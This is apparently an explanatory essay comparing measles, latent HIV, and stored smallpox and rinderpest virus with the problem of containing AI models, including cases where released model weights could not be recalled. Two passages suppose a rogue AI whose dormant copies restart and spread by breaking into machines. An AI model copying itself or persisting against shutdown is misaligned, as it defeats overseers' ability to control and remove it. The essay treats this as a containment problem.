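Europe's latest published decisions are based on 2024 data. Statens Serum Institut (2026), Denmark's national institute for infectious diseases, lists 12 countries in WHO's European region that had never stopped transmission or had already lost elimination, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Six more lost their elimination status on the 2024 data: Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Spain, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. That makes 18 countries, but UNICEF gives the new total as 19.

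The United Kingdom had eliminated measles by 2016, lost its elimination status in 2018, regained it in 2021 and has since lost it again. England had 2,911 laboratory-confirmed cases in 2024 and 957 in 2025, according to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. About 84 percent of England's five-year-olds have had both vaccine doses, below the 95 percent that WHO recommends.

Measles has since declined across the European region, from 127,412 cases in 2024 to 33,998 in 2025. Crisis24, a security consultancy, attributes the fall partly to outbreak response and partly to there being fewer susceptible people in the affected communities. If so, some of the protection came from infection rather than better vaccination, and the communities' immunity will decline as more children are born. Bulgaria has already had a new outbreak. Fakti.bg's *WHO* (2026) reports 530 cases there by 16 August 2026,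 compared with one in the same period of 2025. Only 82 percent of Bulgarian children had received their second dose.

### Gaines County and the national average

The Texas outbreak began in Gaines County, a rural area with a large Mennonite community. About 82 percent of the county's kindergartners had received the measles vaccine, compared with about 94 percent statewide. The county's true rate was probably lower, because the figure left out children taught at home. CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns* gives 158 confirmed cases in the outbreak by early March 2025. The final count was 762, and two unvaccinated children died. Gaines County had 414 of the 762 cases, though fewer than one in a thousand Texans live there.

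A simple example shows why a high average did not prevent this. In a country of one million people where 95 percent are immune to measles, 50,000 are susceptible. If each case would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, and the susceptible people are spread evenly, a case infects an average of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 others, and outbreaks die out. But if 20,000 of the susceptible people live in a community of 50,000 who mostly meet one another, only 60 percent of that community is immune, and a case there infects an average of 0.4 × 15 = 6 others. The national average is still 95 percent, and a case in the rest of the country infects about 0.5 others, fewer than when the susceptible people were spread evenly.

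Infections then spread outside the community. Most of these introductions end quickly, but a large outbreak causes many of them, and some reach another community with low vaccination coverage. By the time Texas declared its outbreak over in August 2025, measles was already spreading in Utah. PAHO therefore asks countries to reach 95 percent coverage in every community rather than on average. Canada had the same problem on a larger scale. The New York Sun's *America at Risk of Losing Measles Elimination Status* (2025) reports that in some Canadian regions only 68 percent of children under two were vaccinated.

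Communities can have low coverage without refusing vaccines. Indigenous people accounted for 22 of the 29 measles deaths that PAHO recorded in the Americas in 2025. In many remote indigenous communities, the distance to a clinic probably matters as much as parents' opinions, and the remedy is regular visits from a vaccination team rather than a campaign against rumours.

### Why there is no eradication campaign

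Measles meets most of the biological criteria for eradication. It persists only in people, and those who recover do not keep spreading it. Laboratories can confirm a case with a blood test or a swab. Two doses of vaccine reduce the risk of illness after exposure by 97 percent. The Americas have also twice stopped transmission across the whole region.

A WHO consultation in 2010 concluded that measles could and should be eradicated. In 2019 WHO's vaccine advisers again judged eradication feasible, but recommended not setting a date until countries had made much more progress. All of WHO's regions have instead committed to eliminating measles by 2030.

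There are practical reasons to be cautious about a campaign to eradicate measles. Ring vaccination, which helped finish off smallpox, works poorly against measles because patients infect others before the rash appears. The campaign would therefore have to immunise nearly everyone in every community, including in war zones. It would have to keep the vaccine cold and have trained staff inject it, whereas volunteers can give polio drops. Only 84 percent of children worldwide receive even a first dose. The polio campaign is also more than 25 years past its first deadline, which makes it harder to ask the same donors and governments to support another campaign.

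The economic case for eradicating measles is also weaker than it was for smallpox. Countries usually give measles vaccine in a combined injection with mumps and rubella vaccines, so they would still have to pay for most of those vaccination visits after measles was gone. Ordinary vaccination programmes have already helped cut measles deaths by 91 percent since 2000, to about 72,000 in 2025, according to WHO estimates.

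The argument for eradication is that no region can eliminate measles permanently while it is common elsewhere. WHO estimates that 9.8 million people caught it in 2025. Of the 59 countries with large or disruptive outbreaks that year, 11 had previously eliminated the disease. When Canada lost its elimination status, PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, warned that the Americas would risk reintroduction until measles was eliminated worldwide (PAHO, 2025).

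## HIV: infection that lies dormant under treatment

HIV stays in the body for life, unlike measles, which people clear when they recover. About 41 million people have HIV, according to Reuters' *Small study shows one-time cell therapy can control HIV infection* (2026). Antiretroviral therapy (ART), a combination of drugs that most patients take daily, stops the virus from multiplying. If they stop taking it, the virus usually returns within weeks, even if blood tests had found none for decades. Removing HIV from one person is a much smaller task than eradicating a disease worldwide, but dormant infection has so far prevented it in nearly every patient.

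### How HIV becomes silent

HIV mainly infects CD4 T cells, white blood cells that help coordinate the immune response. The virus's genes are made of RNA. Inside a cell, one viral enzyme copies them into DNA, and another inserts that DNA into the cell's chromosomes. The cell then reads the viral genes along with its own and produces new virus. Most infected cells die within days.

A few infected cells survive long enough to become resting memory cells, which can live for years and help the body respond quickly to a microbe it has met before. *Molecular Understanding of HIV-1 Latency* explains why the virus becomes inactive in these cells. HIV's genes work only when certain proteins from the cell switch them on, and in a resting cell those proteins stay outside the nucleus. The viral DNA remains in the chromosome, but the cell makes no virus. Researchers call these cells the latent reservoir,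 using "reservoir" to mean cells inside one body rather than a population of animals.

ART only blocks steps in the virus's multiplication, such as copying its RNA into DNA, so it cannot remove latent cells, in which the virus is not multiplying. Immune cells usually miss latent cells too, because they recognise infected cells by fragments of viral protein on the surface, which latent cells generally lack. However, aidsmap's *We finally understand what we have to do* (2026) reports that some cells in the reservoir occasionally release virus, which exposes them to the immune system.

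When a memory cell meets the microbe it recognizes, it becomes active, and the proteins that switch on its own genes can switch on the viral genes too. ART prevents the new virus from establishing itself in other cells. Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Predicting the outcomes of treatment to eradicate the latent reservoir for HIV-1* that about 57 latent cells become active each day in a typical patient. Without ART, most of these cells die before starting a lasting chain of infection, but about 7 percent, or roughly four a day, succeed. The infection then doubles in less than two days. At these rates, it would take about three weeks to become detectable in the blood.

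Clinical experience is consistent with this estimate. Gaebler, Kor and colleagues (2025), in *Sustained HIV-1 remission after heterozygous CCR5Δ32 stem cell transplantation*, write that the virus rebounds within four weeks in most people who stop treatment. Starting ART very early does not reliably prevent this. *Leveraging early HIV diagnosis and treatment in Thailand* describes a trial in which eight people who had begun ART in the first detectable stage of infection stopped treatment. The virus rebounded in all eight, after a median of 26 days.

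### The discoveries of 1997 and the 73-year estimate

When combination treatment arrived in the mid-1990s, some researchers hoped that a few years of it would clear the virus. In 1997, three American research groups reported growing infectious HIV from the resting CD4 cells of patients whose treatment was working well.

The cells are rare. *Why the HIV Reservoir Never Runs Dry* describes an early study that found 0.2 to 16.4 of them per million resting CD4 cells. Patients who had been on ART longer did not have fewer of them. The viruses also generally lacked mutations that would make them resistant to the patient's drugs, which suggests they had survived by staying inactive rather than by multiplying despite treatment.

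Later studies followed patients for up to seven years and found that the reservoir halved about every 44 months. At that rate, a reservoir of a million latent cells would take about 20 halvings, or 73 years, to shrink to one cell, so someone who started ART at 30 would have to continue until the age of 103. *Are T cells the only HIV-1 reservoir?* also gives the figure of 73 years.

Even 73 years now looks too optimistic, because infected cells also divide and copy the viral DNA along with their own. McMyn, Varriale and colleagues (2023), in *The latent reservoir of inducible, infectious HIV-1 does not decrease*, tested 42 people who had been on ART for an average of 22 years and grew virus from 36 of them. If the reservoir had kept halving every 44 months, they would have found about 0.02 latent cells per million. They found 0.62, slightly more than the 0.54 in an earlier group treated for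 less than seven years.

Genetic sequences support cell division as the explanation, because identical viruses probably come from descendants of a single infected cell. In the people who yielded enough virus to compare, about 80 percent of the viruses were identical to another from the same blood sample, compared with 53 percent in earlier studies of people treated for an average of nine years.

McMyn and colleagues had early measurements for only four of the 42 people, so they were mostly comparing different groups of people. A second test, which counts apparently intact viral DNA whether or not it can be activated, suggested that the reservoir was still shrinking, but with a half-life of nine years. By either measure, waiting will not clear the infection within a lifetime. If the reservoir stopped shrinking after seven years, one that started with a million cells would still have about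 270,000.

### How small the reservoir must become

Hill and colleagues calculated how far a treatment would have to shrink the reservoir before a patient could safely stop ART. Their formula for the chance that the virus never returns is:

P = e^(−q × A × p / d)

Here q is the fraction of the reservoir that remains, A is the number of cells that become active each day in an untouched reservoir (57), p is the chance that an active cell starts a lasting chain of infection (0.069), and d is the fraction of the reservoir lost each day (0.00052, equivalent to the 44-month half-life). For an untouched reservoir, A × p / d is about 7,600, which is the expected number of growing infections that the latent cells would eventually start. To have an even chance that none start, the reservoir must shrink roughly 10,000-fold, which lowers that number to about 0.7.

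| Reduction in the reservoir | Predicted result after stopping ART |
|---|---|
| Up to 100-fold | Rebound takes at most about twice as long as usual |
| 1,000-fold | About 55 percent of patients go six months without rebound, but nearly half of those rebound in the next six |
| 2,000-fold | Rebound takes a median of about a year |
| 10,000-fold | Half of patients never rebound |
| 630,000-fold | 95 percent of patients never rebound |

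The first hundredfold reduction in the reservoir achieves little because a reactivated cell still starts a growing infection about once a month. After larger reductions, the delay before the infection returns depends mostly on when the first such cell happens to become active. That could be next month or several years away, so two patients with equally small reservoirs can have very different outcomes.

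These targets assume that the reservoir keeps shrinking with a half-life of 44 months. Hill and colleagues also modelled a case in which cell division exactly balances the losses, and the required reductions were much larger. Measurements by McMyn and colleagues suggest this case may be closer to the truth for people who have been on ART for many years.

The best-known late rebound was in a girl born with HIV in Mississippi. Doctors began treating her 30 hours after birth, and she stopped receiving ART at about 18 months. Ananworanich and Robb (2014), in *The transient HIV remission in the Mississippi baby*, report that the virus then stayed undetectable for 27 months before returning. According to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, laboratories found no HIV antibodies in her blood during the remission and could not grow virus from her resting CD4 cells.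 Yet at least one latent cell must have remained, in a part of her body or blood that the samples did not include.

Such long remissions are unusual even in children. *A child with perinatal HIV infection and long-term sustained virological control* describes a South African boy who was still in remission at nine and a half, after stopping treatment as an infant. Of the 227 children who stopped ART in the same trial, he was the only one to achieve this.

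### The chance that a dormant AI copy restarts

A search for activity would miss both a dormant AI copy and a latently infected cell. But latently infected cells die and divide on their own, whereas a stored file has no biological half-life and multiplies only when a person, a backup program or a running AI copy duplicates it.

Since a file cannot start itself, the risk depends on how often someone or something restarts it. No one has measured that, so the following numbers are purely illustrative. *Models of SIV rebound after treatment interruption that involve multiple reactivation events*, a study of HIV's relative in monkeys, describes a common assumption that the rate of reactivation is proportional to the number of latent cells. Suppose the same holds for files, and that each dormant copy has a 0.1 percent chance of being restarted in any year. The chance of at least one restart among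 n copies is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Dormant copies | At least one restart within a year | At least one restart within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Deleting 990 of 1,000 copies would reduce the yearly risk of a restart from 63 to 1 percent, so an incomplete clean-up could still be very useful. But the risk would recur every year. In Hill and colleagues' formula, the steady loss of latent cells limits how many infections the reservoir can ever start. If dormant copies were not lost in the same way, the expected number of restarts would keep growing, and even ten copies would have a 63 percent chance of at least one restart within a century.

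A restart would not always lead to an outbreak, because the copy would still need to find machines it could break into. Similarly, most latent cells that become active do not cause a rebound. If only one restart in ten led to further spread, the yearly risk of an outbreak from 1,000 copies would be about 10 percent instead of 63.

The calculation also assumes that restarts are independent, but one person might own hundreds of copies, or a running copy might have a list of where the others are. If the average risk per copy stays the same, shared causes like these make restarts rarer but larger. In the extreme case, where one event restarts either all 1,000 copies or none, the chance of any restart in a year is only 0.1 percent, but defenders would face all 1,000 copies at once.

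That average risk could change. Cheaper chips would make restarts more likely, as would a timer or an owner who wanted the agent back. Restarts would be less likely if the owner did not know the copy was there, had lost the key to an encrypted disk, or could not get suitable chips. A proposal for neutralising dormant copies could therefore aim to reduce their number or the chance that each one restarts.

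### Stem-cell transplants

Doctors have freed a few people from HIV by replacing their immune systems. All of them needed a stem-cell transplant for another serious disease, usually a blood cancer. Chemotherapy or radiation first destroys many of the patient's immune cells. The donor's stem cells then produce new immune cells, which attack and gradually replace the patient's remaining ones, including those that carry latent HIV.

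The first was Timothy Ray Brown, known as the Berlin patient. His donor had two copies of a rare mutation, CCR5Δ32, which removes a protein that most HIV strains need to enter a cell. Any virus that survived the transplant would have had few cells to infect. Brown nearly died when the donor's cells attacked his tissues, but aidsmap reports that he had been free of HIV for more than 13 years when he died in 2020.

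Two patients in Boston received transplants from donors without the mutation. Their HIV reservoirs shrank at least 1,000-fold, but Hill and colleagues report that the virus returned about three months after one patient stopped ART and about eight months after the other did. For years, these cases suggested that resistant donor cells were essential to a cure.

More recent cases suggest they are not. Gaebler and colleagues describe a second Berlin patient, whose donor had only one copy of the mutation. In the laboratory, HIV could still infect his new immune cells, yet he has been off ART for more than six years without a rebound. The researchers could not grow any virus from over 130 million of his CD4 cells.

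That test alone could not show that he was cured. It could detect latent cells down to about 0.006 per million, and patients typically have one per million. If a typical patient has a million latent cells in total, he could still have had up to 6,000. His long remission is stronger evidence, because at the rates in Hill and colleagues' model, 6,000 latent cells would start a growing infection about every six weeks. His HIV antibodies also declined to low or undetectable levels, which suggests that his immune system was no longer encountering the virus.

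The number of such cases is growing slowly. Live Science's *'Oslo patient' likely cured of HIV after getting stem cell transplant* describes a man whose brother donated the cells. His doctors learned only on the day of the transplant that the brother had two copies of CCR5Δ32. aidsmap's *Two more people cured of HIV after stem cell transplants* (2026) reports that doctors presented two more cases in July 2026, from Essen and Kansas City. If their remissions last, these patients will be the 12th and 13th people cured this way.

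The Kansas City patient, Zach Fowle, made his name public on 1 December. His doctor does not call the transplant a cure and told KCUR that he would not offer one to someone with HIV who did not also have a blood cancer (*This Kansas City man is helping advance HIV research*, 2026). *Latent HIV Reservoirs in the Central Nervous System* puts the death rate from the procedure at around 10 percent. ART is much safer, so a transplant makes sense only for patients who need one anyway.

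### Waking and killing latent cells

A less dangerous approach, known as "kick and kill", uses drugs to activate latent cells so that the immune system can recognise and destroy them. Patients stay on ART throughout, which prevents the released virus from spreading. Like primaquine, which is used against the dormant liver stage of vivax malaria, this approach targets the inactive infection directly, but primaquine doesn't have to activate the parasites first.

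The RIVER trial was the first randomised test of this approach. According to *Oral abstracts of the 10th IAS Conference on HIV Science* (2019), its 60 participants had all started ART within four weeks of a diagnosis of recent infection, so their reservoirs were probably smaller than usual. One group continued with ART alone. The other also received two vaccines, to strengthen the immune response against HIV, and vorinostat, a drug that activates latent virus. *Therapeutic vaccination following early antiretroviral therapy elicits highly functional T cell responses* reports that participants took up to ten doses of vorinostat over four weeks.

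The additional treatment made no difference to the share of CD4 cells containing HIV DNA, even though the vaccines produced the intended immune response. One likely reason is that the available drugs activate too few latent cells. Hill and colleagues noted in 2014 that drugs of this type had reduced the reservoir by at most tenfold in the laboratory and by less in patients, far short of the 10,000-fold target.

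*HIVconsv Vaccines and Romidepsin in Early-Treated HIV-1-Infected Individuals* describes a smaller trial with a more encouraging result, in which 15 people received a similar vaccine and a different activating drug, romidepsin. When participants later stopped ART, 23 percent kept the virus below 2,000 copies per millilitre of blood for up to 32 weeks. But the reduction in the reservoir was only marginally significant, and the trial had no control group, so it is unclear how much the treatment contributed.

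### Controlling the virus without removing it

The most promising results of 2025 and 2026 came from treatments that help the immune system control HIV after patients stop ART. Researchers call this a functional cure, because the virus remains in the body but does not cause illness. It is closer to controlling a disease in a population than to eradicating it.

In a trial at the University of California, San Francisco, ten people received a vaccine, an immune-stimulating drug and broadly neutralising antibodies, which bind to parts of HIV that vary little between strains. After stopping ART, six kept the virus at low levels for months and a seventh had no detectable rebound after more than 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At San Francisco General, researchers are learning how to control HIV* (2026).

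The trial had no control group, but chance is unlikely to explain its results. International Business Times' *Scientists Train Immune System to Control HIV Without Daily Drugs* cites an analysis in which only about 4 percent of people who stopped ART without other treatment still controlled the virus after 84 days. However, the trial's treatment required about 50 hospital visits per person, and the researchers do not yet know which parts of it were necessary.

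The RIO trial, run mainly in Britain, tested two long-acting antibodies against a placebo. *The promise of bNAbs in HIV cure-related research in chronic infection* (Simon Collins, 2026) reports that six people in the antibody group kept the virus below 1,000 copies per millilitre for 96 weeks, compared with two in the placebo group. It says the six were 25 percent of the antibody group, but they would be 18 percent if the group had 34 people, as Smithsonian Magazine's *New Trials Hint That 'Functional Cure' for HIV May Be Within Reach* reports. In the South African FRESH trial, 4 of 20 participants kept the virus undetectable without ART for a median of a year and a half.

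Deeks, who led the San Francisco trial, has also tested CAR-T therapy, in which researchers modify a patient's T cells to attack HIV and return them to the body. Reuters reports that two of three people who received the standard dose kept the virus very low or undetectable after stopping ART, one of them for more than two years. The modified cells disappeared within weeks, so the researchers cannot yet explain the lasting effect.

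Unexpectedly, the antibody studies found no link between the size of a person's reservoir and how long remission lasted. Hill and colleagues' model predicts a link, but only a small effect until the reservoir shrinks more than a hundredfold, so the findings may not contradict it. The model leaves out the specific immune responses that these treatments try to strengthen, and Hill and colleagues suggested that models might need them to explain remissions lasting several years. Collins reports that longer remissions were associated with stronger immune responses to the person's own virus and less variety among the viruses in the reservoir.

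People in this kind of remission still need regular blood tests, because their latently infected cells can become active at any time. If the virus rebounds between tests, they can infect a sexual partner, whereas effective ART prevents sexual transmission.

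## Smallpox and rinderpest virus kept in laboratories

Stocks of smallpox and rinderpest virus remained in laboratory freezers after eradication. A frozen stock does not keep the virus spreading as a reservoir does, but the virus is not extinct while the stock exists. One accident or theft could restart transmission, and the possible damage grows with time as immunity declines. Routine smallpox vaccination had ended by the early 1980s, so most people alive today have no immunity, and *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* notes that the ban on rinderpest vaccination has left the world's cattle fully susceptible too.

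### The Birmingham infection of 1978

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox on 11 August 1978, less than ten months after the last natural case, in Somalia. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died a month later and is the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother caught it from her and recovered. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself while in quarantine.

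An official inquiry concluded that Parker had caught a strain the laboratory was using, probably through a service duct. A court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and nobody has established the route for certain. Health authorities vaccinated and monitored the two women's contacts, and the outbreak ended. If a laboratory in a rich country with good hospitals could release the virus unnoticed, any other laboratory that kept it could cause another outbreak.

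### Two laboratories and a moving deadline

In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories reported having smallpox virus. WHO persuaded them to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by 1984 only two official collections remained. One is at the CDC in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when it moved to Vector, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

WHO first planned to destroy both collections in 1993, but The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that the United States and other developed countries pressed for a delay. In September 1994 a ten-member WHO committee unanimously agreed that the danger of an accident or an attack outweighed the value of the research, according to Kreeger, in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. Two years later the World Health Assembly set a new date of June 1999, but in 1999 it let the laboratories keep the virus until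 2002 at the latest.

In 2002 the Assembly extended the permission again, this time without a deadline. WHO members agreed to set a new date only once research results allowed a consensus on one. This made retention the default, since countries that wanted to keep the virus no longer had to win a vote for each extension. In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed but again set no date. In its most recent decision, in 2024, it endorsed keeping them. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* puts the next review in 2029, or sooner if needed.

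### The cases for keeping and destroying smallpox virus

The main argument for keeping the virus is that smallpox could return, possibly as a weapon, and the world needs better drugs and vaccines in case it does. The United States argued this at the Assembly in 2011 with the support of 27 countries, according to CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition*. There are no smallpox patients to test drugs on, so experiments with the live virus are the closest substitute.

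WHO's advisory committee agrees. In its 2025 progress report, WHO describes two approved antiviral drugs, tecovirimat and the Russian NIOCH-14, and early signs that mpox (formerly called monkeypox) can become resistant to tecovirimat in rare patients who need long treatment. The committee therefore wants both laboratories to develop more drugs. It is less sure that diagnostic tests need the live virus, and recommends using as little of it as possible for them.

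WHO's member states say the research also helped during recent mpox emergencies. That is a weaker reason to keep smallpox virus, since researchers can study the mpox virus directly.

Those who want the stocks destroyed argue that the research has gone on long enough. People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, made on behalf of three campaign groups, pointed out that WHO's 2011 review had found the approved programme close to its end. The number of projects should then have been falling towards zero, but it was rising. The campaigners have a point about the incentives, because every drug can meet resistance and every test can be improved, so the research may never be finished. Their case is weaker if someone else secretly has the virus, because destroying the two official stocks would leave that one in place. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological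 weapons programme, said that the programme had produced smallpox virus in large quantities.

### The vials found in 2014

On 1 July 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, found six sealed glass vials labelled "variola", the scientific name for smallpox virus. They seemed to date from the 1950s. The CDC tested all six and grew live virus from two. Nobody had caught anything, and the CDC later destroyed the vials.

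The official count of two collections had been wrong for thirty years, though apparently nobody had lied. The people who stored the vials had left, and their successors had no reason to look in the boxes. An inventory can include only what its compilers know they have, so nobody knows how many similar boxes are in other old freezers.

### What the rinderpest survey found

Rinderpest virus was kept in many more places than smallpox virus when its eradication was declared. In *Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era* (2013), Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues surveyed 150 countries and found that 44 laboratories in 35 of them held some form of the virus. Some laboratories were still producing vaccine or running experiments.

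One reason to reduce that number is that each additional laboratory raises the chance of an escape. If each laboratory had a 0.1 percent chance of an escape in any year, a purely illustrative figure, 44 laboratories would together have a 36 percent chance of at least one escape in ten years, and eight would have an 8 percent chance. Hamilton, Visser and colleagues, all from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), called the number of facilities "unacceptably high" in *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* (2015), four years after eradication.

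WOAH and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) have since pressed laboratories to destroy their rinderpest virus or send it to an approved holding facility. Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) report in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* that the number of known holders had fallen to 14 institutes in 12 countries by 2021. They also searched the scientific literature for rinderpest research at laboratories WOAH didn't know about, and found none. This search would have missed any laboratory that kept the virus in a freezer and published nothing about it.

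Several of the directors interviewed at institutes known to hold rinderpest virus could not say exactly what was in their stocks. Four of the 14 institutes were below biosafety level 3, the containment standard that WOAH had required since 2011. Two institutes without approval had no plans to destroy their virus or give it up.

One approved facility also had rinderpest virus it did not know about. During genetic work on peste des petits ruminants (PPR), a related disease of sheep and goats, researchers found rinderpest sequences in a PPR sample. Even a careful check of labels would not have found this virus. The contamination probably happened in the late 1990s, when the institute was handling both viruses, so it had gone unnoticed for about twenty years. The institute destroyed the affected samples, and its records indicated that it had not sent any to other laboratories.

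### Pirbright and the stock that remains on paper

The Pirbright Institute in southern England had studied rinderpest since the 1960s and had a large collection of strains. Its scientists sequenced the full genomes of the archived viruses before destroying them. *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* identifies an accidental laboratory release as the most likely way for rinderpest to return, and gives this as the main reason for destroying the stocks. Pirbright announced in June 2019 that it had destroyed its archived stocks.

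FAO and WOAH had started this approach, known as Sequence and Destroy, in 2015. It addresses a common objection to destruction, that scientists would lose information they might need later. If rinderpest reappeared, for example, they could compare the new virus with the published sequences to work out which stock it came from.

But a virus's genetic sequence can also serve as a stock. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox virus, from published sequence data. Destroying a vial still prevents accidents with that vial and stops anyone from stealing virus that is ready to use. It no longer guarantees that the virus is gone for good, because people with enough skill and equipment might be able to make it again. Supporters of keeping smallpox virus can argue that destruction no longer removes the threat they are preparing for, while opponents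 can argue that nobody needs to keep a virus that scientists could recreate in an emergency.

WHO has tried to limit the risk by restricting who may work with smallpox DNA. Miller reports in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that WHO's advisory committee proposed letting other laboratories handle fragments of up to 20 percent of the genome, an idea that some researchers found controversial. Such limits bind laboratories that follow WHO's rules, but the DNA sequences are public.

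AI laboratories would face a similar choice after shutting down a rogue model. Investigators might want its weights as evidence, and researchers might want them to study why it went rogue or to test ways of detecting other copies. Weights on a disconnected disk would start no new copies, but a thief could use them to undo the clean-up. Laboratories could not sequence and destroy a model as they could a virus, because any record complete enough to rebuild it would amount to a copy of the model. They could delete the weights and keep only a checksum, which would identify exact copies elsewhere but not altered ones, and would be useless for studying behaviour. Inspectors would also have a harder job than with viruses, since copying a file leaves the original unchanged and deleting it does not show whether other copies exist. A workable compromise might be to let one or two laboratories keep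 the weights offline, require permission for each experiment, and make the permission expire. That would help only if the model had never been published, because otherwise anyone could use an archived copy.

### Two ways of supervising a stock

The rules for the two viruses differ most on the long-term future of the stocks. The rinderpest rules here come from WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026).

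| | Smallpox virus | Rinderpest virus |
|---|---|---|
| Approved holders | Two, in the United States and Russia | Eight, in seven countries |
| Inventory | Both laboratories report on their collections to WHO's advisory committee | Each facility keeps an up-to-date inventory, including everything that enters or leaves, and shares it with FAO and WOAH online |
| Inspection | By WHO teams, every two years | By FAO and WOAH teams, regularly and at the facility's expense |
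| Length of permission | No end date; next review by 2029 | Three years |
| Long-term aim | Keep the virus for research | Destroy everything except vaccine, listed vaccine strains and material for making vaccine |

WHO publishes its inspection reports after removing sensitive details, but it has not kept to the two-year inspection schedule. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that includes the Covid-19 pandemic. Inspectors visited Vector again in November 2025 and the CDC in April and May 2026. According to WHO (2026), inspectors at the CDC found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to make further improvements. They rely on the laboratory to carry out the plan. An earlier report, WHO (2017), stated that the CDC remained responsible for safe storage.

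WOAH has more influence over its facilities because their approvals expire. In May 2026 its members renewed the approvals for three years, by 104 votes to none with four abstentions (WOAH, 2026), and gave India's facility a second approval, to store vaccine. The renewals depend on FAO taking equivalent action. A year earlier, WOAH had recommended that all members destroy their field strains (viruses collected from sick animals), and it now classes these strains as non-essential even at approved facilities.

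Incentives, as well as rules, encourage countries to give up rinderpest virus. They lose little, since few scientists still need it, and they save the cost of secure storage and inspections. They also get some credit. At the May meeting, WOAH awarded certificates to the United Kingdom, for destroying all its wild-type rinderpest virus, and to India, which is to reduce its stock gradually. Pirbright remains an approved facility, and approved facilities must accept virus from other countries for storage or destruction.

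The two holders of smallpox virus, by contrast, are rival military powers. If either destroyed its stock, it would have to trust that the other had done the same and that no third country had kept any. Neither can verify that, and the forgotten American vials show that a government may not know about all the virus it holds.

Smallpox virus would in one respect be easier to make extinct than rinderpest virus, because smallpox vaccine contains a different virus, vaccinia. Countries could destroy every sample of smallpox virus and still vaccinate. Rinderpest vaccine contains weakened rinderpest virus. Scientists had hoped to replace it with PPR vaccine, but Budke and colleagues report that PPR vaccine does not protect cattle against rinderpest. This finding led to a decision to maintain and even expand the rinderpest vaccine reserve. Three facilities together had enough vaccine or vaccine seed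 for about 2.5 million doses. Even if every country follows WOAH's rules, weakened rinderpest virus will therefore remain in storage to protect against the return of the wild virus.

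## Model weights that were withdrawn after release

WHO could write to the laboratories that reported having smallpox virus, but a developer that publishes model weights usually doesn't know who downloaded them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall or contain weights after their release. Developers have tried to recall them several times, and each time other people kept copies or put them back online.

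### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In a torrent, people who have a file send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Within days, CyberScoop reported that several torrents offered the model.

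Meta could act only against sites that had an operator. On 20 March it sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing software, about a project that helped people download LLaMA. Other users had made their own copies of the project on GitHub, called forks. Meta alleged that most of the forks infringed its rights in the same way, so GitHub acted against the entire network of 403 projects at once (Meta, 2023). The notice had no effect on the torrents or on files that people had already downloaded.

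Copyright is also an uncertain basis for a recall. According to GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice*, the site restores disputed material within 10 to 14 days if the uploader objects, unless the claimant goes to court. Copyright may not protect weights at all, since a training program produces the numbers. Meta published its next version, Llama 2, for general download that July, which left people with much less reason to look for the leaked one.

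### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. A company that ran open models for its customers was also offering it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. The researchers had announced a version with 70 billion weights but had not yet uploaded it, so users had no copy of it to restore.

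The company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, almost two years after its release. Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in the model's training dataset and had identified the model as the most popular one for generating explicit images. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Safety researchers writing in IEEE Spectrum believed that their questions to the companies had prompted the removal.

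Volunteers had posted a replacement on the same site by 7 September. In April 2025 the download counter on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* stood at 3.77 million. The counter covers roughly the previous month and includes repeated downloads by automated systems, so the number of people who downloaded it was much smaller. In July 2025 someone who could not open the original page asked for help on a forum and got the replacement's address (aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). Other copies were still available in the summer of 2026, including those from flishh (*Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*) and ZXC172 (*Stable Diffusion v1.5*).

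### VibeVoice, 2025

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator that can imitate a person's voice, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the speech-generating code because people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the project log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). In an earlier version, preserved in a copy of the log, Microsoft wrote that it had disabled the whole project until it was confident that such use was no longer possible.

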